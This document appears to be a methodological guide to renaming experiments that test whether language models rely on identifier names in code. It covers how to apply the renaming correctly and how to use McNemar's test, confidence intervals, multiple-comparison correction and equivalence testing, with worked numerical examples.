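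Descriptions and tests have to change along with the code, but replacing every matching word would corrupt some descriptions. In the TLA+ tasks, it would have turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm", because one specification used `Bakery` as an identifier. Bisharat and colleagues therefore always replaced the names that the tests needed but left ordinary lower-case words and module names unchanged, which avoided damage to 45 descriptions. Likewise, "numbers" in the description of `count_positive` is an ordinary word and should stay when the parameter is renamed.

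### A renaming that removed too little

These checks confirm that an edit preserved what it should have. The experimenter also has to confirm that the edit removed what it was meant to remove. Asjad's study of decompiled code shows how easily an edit can fail to do this.

The study tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 relies on the flow of data through a function when it suggests descriptive names. Asjad needed to break the links between the places where a function uses the same variable, but the first version of the experiment swapped the names around consistently, which leaves every link in place. A full draft of the paper reported a result about data flow before an outside reader caught the mistake.

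The missing check is to list every pair of places in the original code that refer to the same variable, then count how many pairs still share a name after the edit. In the complete version of `count_positive`, `total` appears three times, giving three pairs, and `numbers` and `n` each appear twice, giving one pair each. A consistent renaming keeps all five pairs. If the experimenter picks a new name separately for each occurrence, most of the pairs will no longer match.

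In a forty-line check on ten decompiled samples, consistent renaming kept every link, while scrambling each occurrence separately kept 28%. Asjad also tried scrambling names only among variables with the same prefix, to remove the links but keep the type information in the decompiler's prefixes. This left 78% of the links intact, and all of them in six of the ten samples. Only the full scrambling tested what the study set out to test, but it also removed the type information.

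The manipulation worked, but Claude did about as well with scrambled names as with the decompiler's own, as described earlier. Comparing scrambling with consistent renaming isolates the effect of the links better, because both remove the type information. On the 20 newly written functions, Claude's gain was 0.020 smaller with consistent renaming than with scrambling (95% interval for the difference −0.049 to 0.008), so breaking the links did no detectable harm. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no significant differences either, though its intervals were mostly wider.

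The study's detection limit of 0.056 is large for this scale. Claude's names would score 0.237 by chance, and acceptable synonyms score 0.435. The difference is about 0.20, so Asjad could have missed an effect more than a quarter that size.

### Grading, settings and repetition

Tests should check what a program does and call it by the name used in the prompt. In the TLA+ experiment, most of Claude Opus 4.8's drop disappeared when its answers were graded by behaviour.

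The software around the tests can cause false drops too. Asjad also put Claude's rewritten functions back into working programs, and at first they failed about 20 points more often than the decompiler's output. The prompt had asked Claude to rename the functions, but the software that reassembled the programs couldn't find them under their new names. It also mishandled some comments Claude had added and left stray formatting marks in the code. After the repairs, 75 of 125 rewritten programs passed, compared with 77 of the originals.

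These faults affected only the rewritten code. The same could happen in a renaming experiment if the software that extracts a model's answer looks for `def count_positive`. Reading a sample of the failures by hand is a good way to catch this.

The experimenter should fix the model version, prompt, reasoning effort and maximum output length, and report all of them. GPT-5.2's results on CRUXEval are hard to interpret partly because the researchers left its reasoning effort at the default. It also helps to record how many reasoning tokens the model produced, as Asjad did for Gemini, because two models may treat the same setting differently. Running the whole experiment with reasoning on and off would show whether the drop shrinks when a model can write out its working.

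The length limit should leave extra room because new names can use more tokens. In the TLA+ tasks, replacing names with random ones of the same character length raised the average specification length from 1,457 to 1,630 tokens. A tight limit would cut off more of the renamed answers than the original ones.

Each kind of renaming needs several random sets of names, because one set may happen to include a good hint or a confusing pair. The original prompts also need a second run to show how much results vary when nothing changes. When Asjad repeated part of the decompilation study on identical inputs, the conclusions held, but the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rose from 0.039 to 0.056.

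### Testing whether a drop could be chance

Suppose a model solves 300 of 400 tasks with the original names and 280 with new ones. The drop is 5 percentage points, but the test also needs to know which tasks changed:

| | Solved with new names | Failed with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with original names | 260 | 40 |
| Failed with original names | 20 | 80 |

The model lost 40 tasks and gained 20. The other 340 came out the same both times, so McNemar's test ignores them. If renaming had no effect overall, each of the 60 changed tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like 60 tosses of a coin. The test measures how surprising the split is:

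z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.58

A value at least this far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.0098). If the experimenter ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 400 tasks, p would be about 0.11, and the drop would look consistent with chance.

The test has several versions, which give somewhat different answers:

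| Version | p for 40 lost, 20 gained |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0098 |
| Standard with continuity correction | 0.0142 |
| Exact | 0.0135 |
| Mid-p | 0.0099 |

The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 0.0036, from that total. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The exact test was far too cautious. It was meant to give false alarms at most 5% of the time but gave them 2% of the time on average, so it missed more real effects. The false alarm rate never exceeded 5% for the mid-p test or 5.4% for the standard test. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either the mid-p or the standard test and advise against the other two versions, including the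 exact test.

The choice between the exact test and the mid-p test matters most when few results change. In one medical example, seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

A p-value doesn't show how large the drop is, so the report should also give an interval. With N tasks, the standard error of the difference is

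√[lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / N] / N = √59 / 400 ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or 1.2 to 8.8 points.

#### Repeated runs and several comparisons

McNemar's test needs one result per task under each condition. If every task runs with five sets of names, the 2,000 results aren't 2,000 independent pairs, because the model will tend to solve an easy task all five times. One solution is to average the results for each task, then repeatedly draw tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time. Bisharat and colleagues did this with their five samples per task. In their type-inference control, Shen and colleagues similarly grouped variables by project because several could come from the same project.

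The design also allows dozens of comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. The experimenter should choose the important comparisons in advance and correct for their number. Shen and colleagues used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For example, if the smallest p-value were 0.0098, it would pass with four comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0125, but fail with six, where the threshold is 0.0083.

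Small samples can make a test useless from the start. Asjad originally planned to compare five functions with a test whose smallest possible p-value at that size is 0.0625, so no result could have been significant. In an extended sample of 12 textbook functions, the decompiler's type prefixes seemed to help Claude (p = 0.021), but the effect disappeared when all 25 functions were included.

### Showing that a drop is too small to matter

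Suppose the model had lost 35 tasks and gained 25. The drop would be 2.5 points with p = 0.20, which isn't significant. But the 95% interval would run from a gain of 1.3 points to a drop of 6.3, so the result would be compatible with no effect and also with a larger drop than in the first example. *Validation of scrambling methods for vocal affect bursts*, a study of altered voice recordings, makes the general point that failing to reject "no difference" doesn't establish that there is none.

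An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. The experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 5 points, within which a difference is too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a drop of 5 points or more, and another does the same for a gain. If both are ruled out, the experimenter concludes that the true difference lies within the margin. *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, a report of a dental trial, explains that running each test at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

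These examples use a margin of 5 points:

| Tasks | Lost | Gained | Drop in points | McNemar p | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 1.8 to 8.2 | not shown |
| 400 | 35 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.20 | −0.7 to 5.7 | not shown |
| 400 | 32 | 28 | 1.0 | 0.61 | −2.2 to 4.2 | yes |
| 4,000 | 340 | 260 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 to 3.0 | yes |

The result in the second row is inconclusive, because the experiment neither found a drop nor ruled out an important one. In the last row, there is almost certainly a drop, but it is smaller than the smallest drop the experimenter chose to count as important.

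Bisharat and colleagues used this test with a 5-point margin. When they graded by behaviour, the 90% interval for GPT-5's change after renaming was −2.9 to 2.9 points, so its scores counted as equivalent. But GPT-5 solved only 10.9% of the tasks, and as they point out, a 5-point drop would have been almost half of its score. The margin should therefore depend on how well the model does with the original names. For Claude Opus 4.8, they also compared random names with new meaningful ones. The scores differed by 1.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −3.6 to 6.2, so they called the comparison inconclusive.

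Showing equivalence takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose renaming has no overall effect but changes 15% of results, as in the first three rows. An experiment with 400 tasks would have about a 65% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. An 80% chance would take about 510 tasks, or about 3,200 if the margin were 2 points. With HumanEval's 164 problems, the 90% interval would extend almost exactly 5 points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could show equivalence within 5 points only if the pass rates with and without renaming were nearly equal.
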